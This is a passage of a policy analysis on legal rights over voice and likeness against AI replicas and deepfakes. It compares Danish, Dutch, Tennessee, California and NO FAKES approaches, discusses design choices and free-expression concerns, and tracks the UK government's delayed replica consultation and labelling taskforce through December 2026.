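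Minimum terms cover newcomers as well as stars, which reduces the pressure on performers to consent. If every producer has to pay for a replica, none can make free use of it a condition of the job. Asking for permission project by project also helps. Once a series is finished, an actor can refuse to let her replica appear in another production without losing the work she has already done, though she may still worry that the company won't hire her again.

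### Strangers with a cloning tool

A contract binds only the people and companies that agree to it. If the producer of the detective series uses the actor's replica in a film without her permission, she can sue for breach of contract. She can't bring that claim against a fan who clones her voice from clips of the series and posts a fake interview, because the fan has no contract with her.

A contract also doesn't bind companies that aren't party to it. Cushing's promise to Tyburn, for example, didn't bind Lucasfilm. Similarly, if a producer passes an actor's scan to an effects company, the actor has no contract with that company and depends on the producer to impose the limits she agreed.

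Strangers may be the larger threat. Equity (2026) says generative AI has made it "quick and easy" to create and share unauthorised replicas, and that performers are at high risk because recordings of their work are widely available. Better contracts with artists would probably not have prevented the several thousand unauthorised voice clones that Warner and Sony found on streaming services. Most people, including the head teacher in the faked clip, have no performer's contract.

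Equity therefore wants new legal rights as well as better contracts, and repeated that demand in an open letter on 30 November. Such a right could apply to everyone, including fans as well as producers. But performers would still be under pressure to sign, and if the right were assignable, a producer could ask for it as a condition of the job.

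## How a new right over voice and likeness could be designed

If Parliament created a new right, it would have to decide what the right protects, who holds it, whether performers could sign it away, how long it lasts, which acts infringe it, who is liable, and which uses remain allowed for news, art and satire. The March report leaves these questions open. The UK government proposes to explore which further kinds of "unacceptable imitation" the law should prohibit, and whether stronger commercial protection for performers should be part of a wider right to one's own image. It also says it needs to understand other countries' approaches better.

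### Laws and bills in other countries

Denmark's bill would give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of themselves. Nine political parties agreed on the plan in June 2025, according to Kulturministeriet, the Danish culture ministry, but it has been delayed. An early account, the law firm Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, gave a start date of 31 March 2026, and a later draft gave 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament doesn't appear to have voted on it yet. The Danish terms described below come from the ministry's earlier *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, and the October bill may have changed some of them.

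The Dutch MP Rosemarijn Dral has proposed a similar right for the general public. It would be added to the Dutch law on neighbouring rights (the rights of performers, producers and broadcasters). *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) still treated it as a proposal in July.

Most American states have a right of publicity, which lets people stop others from using their identity commercially. Tennessee extended its version to AI imitations with the ELVIS Act. California passed two narrower laws, AB 2602 on performers' contracts and AB 1836 on replicas of the dead. The NO FAKES bill would create a national right.

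| Law or bill | Who it protects | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Everyone, with an extra right for performers | Realistic digital imitations shared with the public | Bill introduced in October 2026 |
| Netherlands | Everyone | Deepfakes of people | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Tennessee: ELVIS Act | Everyone | Name, photograph, voice and likeness | In force since July 2024 |
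| California: AB 2602 | People who work under contract | Vague contract clauses on replicas | In force since January 2025 |
| California: AB 1836 | Dead people whose identity has commercial value | Replicas in films, programmes and sound recordings | In force since January 2025 |
| US: NO FAKES | Everyone | Highly realistic digital replicas | Still a bill in March 2026 |

Several European countries have protected personality for much longer, mainly for reasons of privacy and dignity. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands have image rights in their copyright laws, and Italy also has a strong commercial right of publicity. A 1965 Danish court decision supports the principle that nobody may use a person's picture commercially without consent. The new sections in the Danish bill would supplement that principle. The UK has no equivalent principle, so copying the bill alone wouldn't give people the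 same protection.

### Face, voice, mannerisms and style

The Danish draft protects appearance, voice, movements and other features that make a person recognisable. A single feature, such as a very distinctive voice, is enough if an imitation of it could be confused with the real person. The imitation also has to be realistic. The ministry's examples suggest that a convincing video of a politician with subtle fangs or elf ears could still count, but one that gives her neon green skin and pink eyes probably wouldn't. A digital painting of her wouldn't count either, because nobody would mistake it for a real recording.

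Under this test, the ministry says, an imitation clearly marked as digitally generated will not usually cause enough confusion to be covered by the general right. Such a label could therefore defeat a claim in Denmark, just as it could defeat a claim for passing off in the UK.

The NO FAKES bill avoids the problem by covering replicas that are highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person, whether or not anyone was fooled. Tennessee law goes further by protecting a person's name as well as their voice and likeness, and by including a simulation in its definition of a voice.

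Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science committee, has suggested an even broader bill. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* sets out the bill, which would ban anyone from creating a "digital twin" of a person without their explicit consent. She planned to present it on 9 September 2026 under the ten-minute rule, which allows an MP a short speech but rarely leads to a law. The provisional definition of a digital twin includes deepfakes and electronic models of a person's knowledge, personality or preferences. A supermarket's model of what a customer will buy next might therefore qualify, even though it doesn't look or sound like the customer.

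Onwurah's concern about companies that build such profiles is reasonable, especially for children, because toys and cameras can collect data about them from birth. But a profile and a cloned voice cause different kinds of harm, and a law covering both would have to regulate most online advertising before it could help a narrator whose voice had been copied.

Some authors, visual artists and members of the government's technical working group wanted protection for style. The Association of Photographers complained that someone can type "in the style of" a photographer and get hundreds of imitations to sell. Others in the group thought style was a separate issue from deepfakes of individuals, and they were probably right. Many singers share a breathy tone or a way of sliding into a note. If one of them owned that style, she could stop the others from singing in their natural voices. A right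 over replicas can protect the combination of features that identifies a singer without giving her control of each feature.

### Performers or everyone

In the copyright consultation, Equity asked for a set of new rights for performers, including image rights and stronger performers' and moral rights. The Council of Music Makers, which represents music creators, wanted a digital replica right, arguing that it could help protect musicians against misappropriation and false endorsements and also let them earn money from replicas. In *Beyond Copyright*, written for the Musicians' Union, Bosher considers how a broader personality right could give creators more control over their image and voice.

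The campaign has since widened beyond performers. On 30 September 2026 Equity called for personality rights, and its general secretary, Paul W Fleming, said the risks from replicas "are there for anyone". The Mills & Reeve campaign, which began the same month, also wants a right for everyone. Its supporters include the footballers Lucy Bronze and Cole Palmer and the doctor and broadcaster Alex George, who has described fake content that showed him endorsing health products, according to Business Quarter.

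A right for performers alone would be easier to add to existing law, but it would not protect a head teacher shown in a faked clip or a woman whose likeness appears in a gym's advert. It would also raise the question of who counts as a performer, and whether that includes a shopkeeper who talks to customers in her online videos. A general right would make that question less important.

Denmark plans to have both a general right, which would protect a person's features, and a performers' right, which would protect an artist's performance, such as a song or a comedy routine. The general right would apply to imitations of people of any nationality, but the performers' right would cover only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area. A British singer who lives in Leeds could therefore use the general right against a clone shared in Denmark, but not the performers' right.

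Some wanted Parliament to wait before choosing a model. Mathilde Pavis, an academic and lawyer who specialises in digital cloning, suggested first mapping the "digital replica economy". The British Copyright Council wanted an analysis of how a new right would affect established bargaining between unions and producers. That matters more now that Equity and Pact have negotiated their own terms on replicas, which a statutory right could strengthen or conflict with. The trade body techUK asked for a balanced and tailored approach, and Anthropic said new rules should "avoid overbreadth that impedes new creativity and expression". Anthropic and the companies techUK represents might be liable under a broad right, but lawmakers would have to address the same concern from film-makers and comedians.

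### Why performers want a right they can't sign away

Assigning a right means transferring it to someone else. If a singer assigned the right over her voice to a record label, the label would decide who could make replicas of it, and she might need its permission to make one herself. If she only licensed the right, she would keep it and allow the label certain uses, such as a replica on one album over three years.

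In its consultation, the UK government found that some performers wanted control over their voice and likeness that they couldn't assign to others, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted an assignable right.

Performers have good reason to worry about a replica right that can be assigned. A singer may sign her first contract at 19, when she has little bargaining power and no idea what her voice will be worth. If she assigns the copyright in an album, she can usually make another after the contract ends, but a label that owns the right to replicate her voice can keep making new recordings that compete with hers for the rest of her life. Performers would probably assign the right to companies in a standard clause, as they often do with their existing rights, and it would then be valuable mainly to the companies they wanted protection from.

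The commercial case for assignment is also serious. Labels have the lawyers and staff to act against thousands of clones, which most singers lack. A label that spends a large sum promoting a singer will also want to be sure she can't license a replica to a competitor. If the label fully owns the right, it can more easily enforce it, borrow against it and sell it with the rest of a catalogue.

But a licence can meet most of these needs. It can be exclusive, so the singer can't make a deal with a competitor, and the law can allow the label to sue on her behalf. Under the NO FAKES bill, a living person can't assign the right but can license it in writing for up to ten years, or five for a child. The licence must describe the intended uses in reasonable detail. The record label sector told the UK consultation that it supported this bill, so at least some labels can presumably accept a right that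 performers keep. In Tennessee, people can assign the right freely. The Danish draft allows people to transfer consent, and the right to use an imitation later, by agreement.

A ban on assignment wouldn't be enough by itself. Moral rights can't be assigned either, but contracts often require British authors and performers to waive them. A singer who granted a permanent, exclusive licence for every use would be little better off than one who had assigned the right. The law would also have to limit waivers and restrict how long and how vague licences can be.

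California's AB 2602 limits contracts in this way without creating a new right. A clause that lets a company use a replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person is unenforceable if it both lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses and was agreed without a lawyer or union representing the performer. A vague clause can therefore still be enforceable if the performer's lawyer negotiated it. The law covers new performances by replicas from 2025, apparently including those made under older contracts. The Danish changes would apply only to agreements made after they take effect, so they wouldn't help the actor who signed away her performance in 1998.

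Parliament could also guarantee that performers are paid. UK law already gives them a right to a fair share of the income when a broadcaster plays a commercial sound recording, and they can assign that right only to a collecting society. Under a similar rule for replicas, a singer would earn money each time a label used her replica, even if she had signed a bad licence.

A right that performers can license but not assign, with a maximum term and a ban on blanket waivers, would therefore be the better choice. Some performers would be worse off. A retired actor who wanted to sell her voice outright for a large sum couldn't, and a ten-year licence would probably bring in less.

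### Protection after death

Peter Cushing's case shows how much the choice of term matters. He died in 1994, so the Danish rule would protect him until the end of 2044, 50 years after the year of death. California's 70-year term would last until 2064. Tennessee's first ten years would have ended in 2004, and his estate would have kept the right after that only by continuing to use it commercially. The NO FAKES bill also starts with ten years and allows renewals while the estate is using the right, up to 70 years in total. Onwurah's bill might not cover the dead at all.

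The Danish ministry justifies long protection on the grounds that replicas of the dead can distress their families and that people can use them to spread false information. The first reason weakens as close relatives die, while historians and film-makers may become more interested in the person. If a drama in 2040 used a replica of a prime minister who died in 1995, the Danish term would still give the heirs some control over it, unless an exception applied. A short term that an estate can renew only while it uses the right better fits the commercial reason for protection, but does little for a family that wants the person left alone. A ban on replicas that would seriously distress living close relatives might suit such families better than a property right.

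Death also complicates the argument about assignment, because a singer's right over her voice must either end when she dies or pass to someone else. A law could prohibit her from assigning the right during her lifetime and still let her leave it to her children.

### Making, sharing and profiting

The Danish draft prohibits people from making a realistic imitation of someone available to the public without that person's consent, whether or not they profit from it. It doesn't prohibit creating one in private. A parent who posts a faked clip of a head teacher would infringe the right, but a boy who clones his sister's voice for a joke at home would not.

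A right limited to uses for profit would be narrower. It would cover the kettle company from the earlier example, but not the parent. The traditional American right of publicity has roughly this limit, because it protects the commercial value of an identity. Tennessee now goes further by also letting people sue anyone who publishes their voice or likeness knowing the use was unauthorised.

Onwurah's ban would apply as soon as someone creates a twin. This would protect people before a replica could leak, and it would cover a company that uses a clone internally and never publishes it. It would also cover much more activity that does no harm. A student who made a replica of a lecturer to test a deepfake detector would need either explicit consent or an exemption, such as the one Onwurah suggests for educational research. For most replicas, a rule on sharing is probably enough. UK law already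 makes it a crime to create fake intimate images of adults, which are the most harmful private replicas, and data protection law covers many companies that build a clone.

A rule that covers only public sharing would not apply to a phone call to a grandmother in her grandson's cloned voice, because a call to one person isn't public. Fraud law covers the grandmother, but the new right would not help the grandson.

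### Users, toolmakers and platforms

The person who shares a replica is the obvious one to hold liable but is the hardest to find, so Denmark designed its law mainly to make platforms act. IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, explains that once sharing an imitation without consent is unlawful, people can report it to platforms as illegal content. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers content that is illegal under EU or national law, would govern enforcement.

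The UK can't copy this part of the Danish design directly. Its Online Safety Act defines illegal content by reference to criminal offences, so a right enforced only through civil claims wouldn't trigger the same duties. Under an older rule the UK kept from EU law, a platform can become liable if it knows content is unlawful and doesn't remove it. This gives platforms some reason to respond to complaints, but Parliament would probably have to add a notice procedure to get the result Denmark wants.

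The Danish method is controversial even in the EU. Preiss (2026), in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, reported that the European Commission thought the draft risked breaching EU rules and expanding platforms' liability. The Commission also questioned whether intellectual property law was the right tool. The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz had made a similar criticism, which the Danish parliament's culture committee (Kulturudvalget) put to the minister in *Spørgsmål 26*. The committee pointed to an apparent paradox in using copyright, which normally helps people share and sell creative work through licences, to stop people from sharing imitations.

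In its draft, the ministry answers that copyright law already covers much of the material people use to make replicas. This is a fair point about performers, but it has little to do with the head teacher. For the UK, a separate law would suit a general right better, as some representatives told officials when arguing that replicas don't belong in copyright. A separate law would also make assignment easier to reject, because lawyers usually treat intellectual property as something people can sell.

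It is harder to decide when toolmakers should be liable. In Tennessee, a company can be liable if the main purpose or function of its software is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. The NO FAKES bill has a similar test. Under such a test, a company that runs a website offering clones of famous singers would probably be liable, while the maker of a general voice generator that some customers misuse would probably not. This approach would fit with existing British law, because the new offence on nudification tools also depends on a tool's purpose. But it gives developers of general tools less reason to add safeguards. The nudification offence already has a defence for companies that take reasonable steps, though such a defence encourages safeguards only if those companies could otherwise be liable.

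Lawmakers also have to decide whether someone can infringe the right without knowing that a voice or likeness is fake. The Danish draft doesn't require intent, so a radio station could infringe the right by broadcasting a cloned voice that it believed was genuine. Tennessee's law requires knowledge. A sensible compromise would let the person imitated stop an innocent broadcaster from repeating the clip, but claim money only from someone who knew or should have known the voice was cloned.

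### Remedies

Under the Danish draft, a person could claim compensation and have an imitation removed, but whoever shared it wouldn't face a criminal penalty under the new sections. For someone whose voice has no established price, the right's usefulness may depend on the amount of compensation.

California's AB 1836 sets minimum damages of $10,000 for an infringing replica of a dead person, and the NO FAKES bill would set minimums starting at $5,000. If a UK law set a minimum of £5,000, the voice actor who normally charges £400 could claim more than 12 times her fee. That could give the infringer a reason to answer a solicitor's letter. The same minimum would be harsh on a teenager who posted a clone of a friend, so it would be better to apply it only to businesses or deliberate abuse.

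Parliament could also open the small claims track of England's specialist intellectual property court to replica claims, even if the new right weren't part of copyright law. The track is for disputes worth up to £10,000, and the loser usually pays little of the other side's costs.

### The free-expression objection

The Motion Picture Association warned that even a narrow law could chill free speech, and called free expression "the essence of storytelling as well as parody". Its argument starts from the fact that journalists, novelists and film-makers regularly tell stories about real people without their permission. The public benefits most when the subject would have refused. A film about a corrupt minister might need a replica to show him at 25, or to recreate a meeting that nobody filmed. If he controlled replicas of himself, he could refuse, or agree only if the script became kinder.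 The film-makers could defend themselves against a defamation claim by proving that the story was true, but that defence might not work against a claim under a replica right.

Exceptions for art and satire don't fully answer this objection, because a film-maker has to rely on them before knowing whether a court will agree that they apply. Broadcasters and insurers dislike that risk, so they may ask for the subject's permission even when the law doesn't require it, or cut the scene. A student or a comedian who works alone often can't afford the legal advice available to a large studio.

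Platforms add to the problem because they risk little by removing a satirical video when a politician complains, but may face a legal claim if they keep it up. Even if the comedian successfully challenges the removal, the video may return too late for voters to see it before an election. For example, a platform might remove it three days before the vote and restore it two weeks later.

Opponents can also argue that existing law already deals with many harmful replicas, so a new right would mainly restrict speech that Parliament has so far chosen to allow.

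Real cases suggest that these worries are reasonable. In October 2024 an American judge blocked most of a separate Californian law on election deepfakes after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody with a cloned voice sued. In Denmark, Stampe told reporters about a video that made her appear to say something she hadn't said. She accepted that it might have had the word "satire" at the end or come from a satirical page, but said she still found it deeply intrusive. Her reaction is understandable, but it also shows that politicians, who would hold the right like anyone else, may be tempted to use it against satire.

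### How far exceptions and a narrow definition answer it

The best reply to the objection is that a narrow right would not affect most storytelling. It wouldn't apply to a novel, a newspaper article, a cartoon, an impressionist or an actor in a wig. The makers of the film about the minister could still cast a young actor. The right would only restrict making the real man appear to say or do something he never did, and people can criticise him just as strongly without doing that.

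The second part of the reply is that the ELVIS Act, AB 1836 and the NO FAKES bill all have exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody. AB 1836 and the NO FAKES bill also cover documentary and biographical works, which should protect much of what the Motion Picture Association wants to make. The Danish draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society, and has separate rules for news reporting.

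This reply works for ordinary drama and obviously unreal satire, but less well for satire that depends on realism. Part of the joke may be that viewers believe the video for a few seconds, which also makes it risky under a test based on confusion. The Danish exemption does not apply if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reported that the October bill keeps such a limit.

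Justitia, a Danish think tank that works on civil liberties, objected that this limit could leave satirists unsure what they can publish, because Danish law doesn't clearly define misinformation. The culture committee put the objection to the minister in *Spørgsmål 29* and asked whether the government had documented any deepfake that had threatened Danish democracy. Under the ministry's draft, courts would weigh the quality of the imitation, its words, its setting and how plausible it looks. Those are sensible factors for a judge, but a comedian couldn't tell from them in advance whether a video is lawful. Stampe has acknowledged that the line will be hard to draw and says the courts will have to draw it.

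A UK law could reduce this uncertainty. It could exempt satire and political comment unless the person sharing the replica meant people to believe it, or knew that they would believe it and that it was likely to cause serious harm. It could also require platforms to quickly restore a removed video if its maker objects to the removal, unless the complainant goes to court. The NO FAKES bill penalises people who knowingly send false complaints, and similar penalties in the UK would be useful against politicians and companies with large legal budgets.

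With rules like these, the reply answers most of the objection, though some cautious broadcasters will still cut lawful scenes. But having no such right also harms speech, because a person whose cloned voice endorses a cause she opposes has lost some control over her own speech. If the right came without such rules, particularly those on wrongful removals, the Motion Picture Association would be right to expect a chilling effect, and amateur satirists would probably suffer more from it than the association's members.

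### Two cases under a broad and a narrow right

Parliament could create either a broad personality right or a narrow digital replica right. The broad right would cover any public use of a person's name, face or voice without consent, whether a human or a machine made the imitation, and courts would weigh free expression in each case. The narrow right would cover only realistic digital imitations that people could confuse with the real person, and the law would list exceptions for news, satire and art.

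| Situation | Broad personality right | Narrow digital replica right |
|---|---|---|
| Advert with a famous singer's cloned voice | Covered | Covered |
| Advert with the cloned voice of an actor few people know | Covered | Covered only if people can identify her |
| The same advert, clearly labelled as an AI voice | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Advert with a human mimic | Covered | Not covered |
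| Realistic AI parody of the prime minister | Covered, but free expression probably protects it | Covered, but the satire exception probably protects it |
| Stage impression or cartoon of the prime minister | Covered, but free expression almost certainly protects it | Not covered |

The kettle company's advert uses a voice copied from a working actor's online samples. Under the broad right, the actor has a simple claim because the company used her voice to sell a product without asking. The company has only a weak free-speech argument, and it couldn't avoid the claim by hiring a mimic. The singer Bette Midler won a similar case in California after a Ford advert used one of her former backing singers to imitate her.

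The narrow right could fail her for the same reason that passing off does. If few listeners know her voice, the company can argue that nobody could confuse the clone with her. A judge might accept evidence from her friends, her agent or casting directors, but the result would be uncertain. A spoken notice that the voice was artificial would weaken her claim further. Parliament could solve both problems by adding an alternative test that covers a replica made from a person's own recordings, whether or not listeners recognise it or are misled by it. She could then use the company's files to prove her case. The test wouldn't cover ordinary synthetic voices blended from thousands of speakers.

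In the other case, a comedian uses AI to make a realistic video of the prime minister at a lectern in Downing Street, announcing that households will take turns to have their bins emptied. The caption says it is satire. The comedian should win under either design, but the broad right would affect more comedy. It would also cover stage impressions and newspaper cartoons of the prime minister, and their makers would depend on a court's view of free expression. The narrow right wouldn't cover these works, so their makers wouldn't need a defence.

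Suppose a stranger then downloads the comedian's video, removes the caption and posts it as news. Under the Danish limit, the satire exception would probably still apply if the video only caused some confusion about bins. It might not apply if the prime minister seemed to announce that polling stations would close early, because people could lose their chance to vote. A UK exception based on the sharer's intention would treat both reposts as deception but still protect the comedian's own post. Platforms would find this difficult to apply at scale. A fingerprint search is the quickest way to find every copy, but it would match both the comedian's post and the stranger's, so somebody would have to read the captions before deciding which one to remove.

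## How the two commitments are being carried out

By 6 December 2026 the government did not appear to have carried out either of the promises Kendall made in March. No public record showed that the summer consultation on digital replicas had opened, that the AI Labelling Taskforce had any members, or that its autumn report had come out. The UK had since changed prime minister, and the department that made the promises no longer existed. The consultation may still open this month, because the culture department reportedly said in late November that it would begin before the end of the year.

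### From a promise to a rule

A minister's promise has no legal force, and a successor can drop it. To turn the promise on replicas into a new right, the government would normally hold a public consultation, announce its decision and then draft a bill, which both Houses of Parliament would have to pass. Ministers could then delay the start of some sections, as they did with the offence of creating fake intimate images.

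The government could achieve some results without a bill, by publishing guidance on how existing law applies to voice clones or agreeing a voluntary code with industry. Both are quicker, but neither would give the little-known narrator a new legal claim. An individual MP can also introduce a bill, as Onwurah planned to do in September with her ban on digital twins, but few such bills become law without the government's support.

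The copyright consultation gives an idea of how long the usual route takes. It lasted ten weeks and closed on 25 February 2025, and the government published its conclusions almost 13 months later. Under the government's consultation principles, departments should respond within 12 weeks or explain why they can't. If the replica consultation opened on 31 December 2026 and also lasted ten weeks, it would close on 11 March 2027. A response within 12 weeks would come by early June 2027, while one that took as long as the copyright response would come at the end of March 2028.

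The bill that became the Data (Use and Access) Act took about eight months to pass. If ministers introduced a bill on replicas straight after their response and it took as long, it would become law in early 2028 on the faster timetable or late 2028 on the slower one. These dates allow no time for drafting, so the bill would probably become law later.

### What a taskforce can require

The AI Labelling Taskforce would only propose best practice to the government. A taskforce can't require labels, fine companies or demand their data unless an Act gives it those powers. Ministers could ask companies to adopt the proposals, put them into official guidance or ignore them. Ministers would need a new Act, or a power in an existing one, to make a platform such as Instagram show labels.

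Companies can still choose to follow voluntary rules, and some have signed the EU's code on marking AI content. But that code helps them comply with a law, while a British code would have no labelling law behind it.

The Online Advertising Taskforce, which already brings together the UK government and the advertising industry, is an example of how such a body can work. It has a secretariat and working groups, including a recent one on AI, and publishes a progress report with its objectives for the following year.

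### The Lords report and the government's reply

On 6 March 2026, twelve days before Kendall's announcement, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own report on AI, copyright and the creative industries. The law firm Wiggin's *AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* lists its five main recommendations. The peers wanted the government to:

- rule out a copyright exception that would make owners opt out of AI training
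- protect people against unauthorised digital replicas and harmful imitations of their style
- require AI developers to be open about their training data
- help to create a fair market for licences
- give priority to "sovereign" AI models, meaning ones under national control.

They also asked for a decision on AI and copyright policy within 12 months, according to *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) from SCL, an association for technology lawyers. That would mean a decision by early March 2027. If the replica consultation opens at the end of December and lasts ten weeks, it will still be open when that deadline passes.

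The committee published the government's reply in May. Ministers agreed that the law on replicas was outdated. They said they would hold a consultation and study the rights other countries were creating, but did not promise a new law. Much of the rest repeated what the government had said in March.

The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, was glad that ministers no longer preferred an opt-out. But she said best practice wouldn't make developers open enough about their training data, and that "only a mandatory framework" would create a level playing field. Her objection was about training data, but it also applies to voluntary labels, because a company that doesn't label its content may gain an advantage over one that does.

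SCL also reported, probably mistakenly, that the government had already set up the labelling taskforce. On 22 May, the day SCL published its article, Narayan told MPs that the government had "committed to establishing" one, and on 5 June still called it "forthcoming".

### A new prime minister and new departments

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July and within days appointed Narayan as the UK's first Minister for AI, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Burnham also broke up the technology department. By September, Narayan (2026) was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had taken over other parts of the old department's work, and the culture department had added "Digital" to its name.

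Even one letter about AI could now need answers from two ministers. On 4 September Onwurah, as chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about AI safety and a possible conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research agency. She addressed the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), to both the Cabinet Office and the new business department. McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered the part about ARIA and said the Minister for AI would reply separately on safety.

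Responsibility for labels and replicas is similarly unclear. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring AI developers to disclose the works they train on. It passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response, and the business department replied on 27 August that the government was "taking forward work" on labelling and replicas. In November, however, the culture department commented on the replica consultation. The government does not appear to have said publicly which minister is in charge of either promise.

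Burnham has also created the prime minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which is separate from the AI Labelling Taskforce. The Cabinet Office published *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) about it on 24 July. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that a senior official, Ollie Ilott, would lead it. TLT expected the AI Taskforce to work on skills and matching people to jobs, and on cutting through what Narayan called the "slop of AI". Narayan's own early priorities, according to TLT, were chip manufacturing and AI-powered drones.

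Campaigners tried to get the new government's attention over the summer. In August, *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (Keeley, 2026) appealed directly to the prime minister. In late August, a group of actors called for a law against voice cloning. On 1 September, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would consult on the risks. The consultation had already been promised in March, so the main news was that the new government had kept the plan.

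### The letter of 13 October

Caroline Dinenage, a former culture minister, chairs the Commons committee that scrutinises the culture department. In *If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), an interview with ALCS, which collects royalties for writers, she described the committee's role as holding "the Government's feet to the fire".

On 13 October Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, media and online safety. The culture department had said it would work with other departments on AI and copyright, but she couldn't tell which department was leading. She didn't want ministers to overlook the creative industries in their AI strategy, and mentioned the use of artists' images and voices in deepfakes and replicas. She wrote that many people in those industries had been relieved in March, but that the government still hadn't said what regulation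 it planned, while the technology was developing quickly. She wanted rules that would give creators, rights holders and audiences confidence that AI was supporting British talent.

She asked Murray six questions:

1. Who in the government is now responsible for AI and copyright?
2. What are the department's ministers and officials doing to make sure that the AI strategy reflects copyright and creators' interests?
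3. When does the government expect to open the replica consultation, originally due in summer 2026?
4. How far has it got in setting up the labelling taskforce, and does it still expect an interim report in autumn 2026?
5. What is it doing to support collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses the work of many creators, including smaller and independent ones?
6. When will it publish its review of how creators can control their works online, including technical standards and best practice on disclosing training data?

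The third question is good evidence that the consultation had not opened by mid-October, since the chair of this committee would almost certainly have known if it had. The fourth is weaker evidence about the taskforce, because ministers could have started recruiting members without telling her.

Dinenage asked for a reply by 30 October. No reply appears to have been published by 6 December, though Murray may have sent one that the committee didn't publish.

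### Where the promises stood on 6 December

The most recent expected start date for the replica consultation comes from Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), which reported on 30 November that the culture department expected it to begin before the end of the year. The date is second-hand because Inquisitr, whose newsroom uses AI tools, drew on other outlets' reports, but it fits what ministers had said before.

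| Date in 2026 | Replica consultation | Labelling taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Promised for summer | Promised, with an interim report in autumn |
| 22 May | Still promised for summer | Still to be set up, report still due in autumn |
| 5 June | No update | "Forthcoming" |
| 27 August | Work continuing | Work continuing |
| 1 September | Government says it will consult | No update |
| 13 October | Dinenage asks when it will open | Dinenage asks about progress |
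| 30 November | Reportedly due before the end of the year | No update |
| 6 December | No record that it has opened | No record of members or a report |

If the consultation opens on 31 December, it will be more than three months late, even if summer is taken to end at the September equinox. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, opened on 2 December, doesn't fulfil the promise because it covers only abusive images of women and girls.

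The taskforce may already exist, since ministers can appoint members and hold meetings before they publish a list of names. The interim report was due in autumn, which ended on 30 November by the meteorological calendar but lasts until 21 December by the astronomical one, so it may not be late yet. If it appears by then, the taskforce will either have worked unannounced for some time or have written it very quickly.

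### Equity's open letter and the petitions

Equity addressed its open letter of 30 November to Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary. The signatories include Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Brian Cox, Emma Thompson and Stephen Fry.

They want everyone, "whether performer, politician or member of the public", to have rights over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness. According to Inquisitr, the union's plan would give professional performers a property right that they could license for agreed uses and periods, while anyone could object to an unauthorised replica or to having something falsely attributed to them.

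The intimate-image offences and data protection law already cover some replicas, so the signatories overstate the gap when they write that there are currently "no protections in place". John Enser of the law firm CMS was more accurate when he said that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas.

Reports of how many people signed the letter differ widely. The Guardian reported more than two dozen, Equity more than 5,000 of its members, and Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet Urge UK Government to Combat AI Deepfakes*, more than 6,000 people. The lowest figure probably covers only the well-known names. The others may differ because people were still signing. According to its page on Megaphone UK, the letter reached 1,000 signatures on 23 November and 5,000 two days later. The letter is written for Equity's "members and supporters", so some signatories may not be performers.

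In a brief answer, the culture department said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation", a phrase Kendall had used in March. Nandy doesn't appear to have replied to the letter publicly. Equity reported that she had promised at the Labour conference on 30 September to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", but that pledge wouldn't help someone whose voice an advertiser had cloned.

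Two petitions make similar demands. Bosher, who had written about personality rights for the Musicians' Union, launched one in early December, according to Noizii's *UK Petition Launched for Personality Rights Protection* (2026). In *Strengthen copyright laws on our voices*, a petition on Parliament's website, Caulfield asks for everyone to own the copyright in their own voice. It had 583 signatures in late August and needs 10,000 by 6 January 2027 to get a government response. Equity's letter collected 5,000 signatures in six days, but the faster pace probably reflects the union's large membership and famous supporters more than any difference in what the public wants.

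### The government's case for taking time

Ministers asked for patience before they made the two commitments. In December 2025 Baroness Twycross told the Lords that action on replicas needed "careful consideration given the complex legal landscape", as Parallel Parliament's *Arts* (2025) records. The following month Murray said the priority on AI and copyright was to "get this right - not legislate prematurely", according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2026). In its August reply to the petition, the business department said the government would change copyright law only if it was confident that the changes were workable and supported creators, the AI sector and the wider economy.

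There are good reasons for this. Ministers had already been forced to drop their preferred copyright exception, respondents hadn't agreed on a replica right, and a badly drafted right could restrict satire. In *A reset not a retreat on AI copyright*, the trade body techUK called the subjects in the March programme important but doubted that agreement on them would be any easier for ministers to reach.

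Ministers can also learn from Denmark's replica bill and the EU's new marking duties. The European Commission is reviewing its 2019 copyright directive too, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*.

These are good reasons to be careful about a bill but much weaker reasons for a late consultation, because a consultation is how the government would collect the evidence it lacks. The change of government is a better explanation. Burnham reorganised the departments in July, when officials should have been preparing to publish the paper, and new ministers would have wanted to read it first. That could easily explain a delay of a few months, but not the continuing uncertainty about who is responsible.

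### What the delay costs

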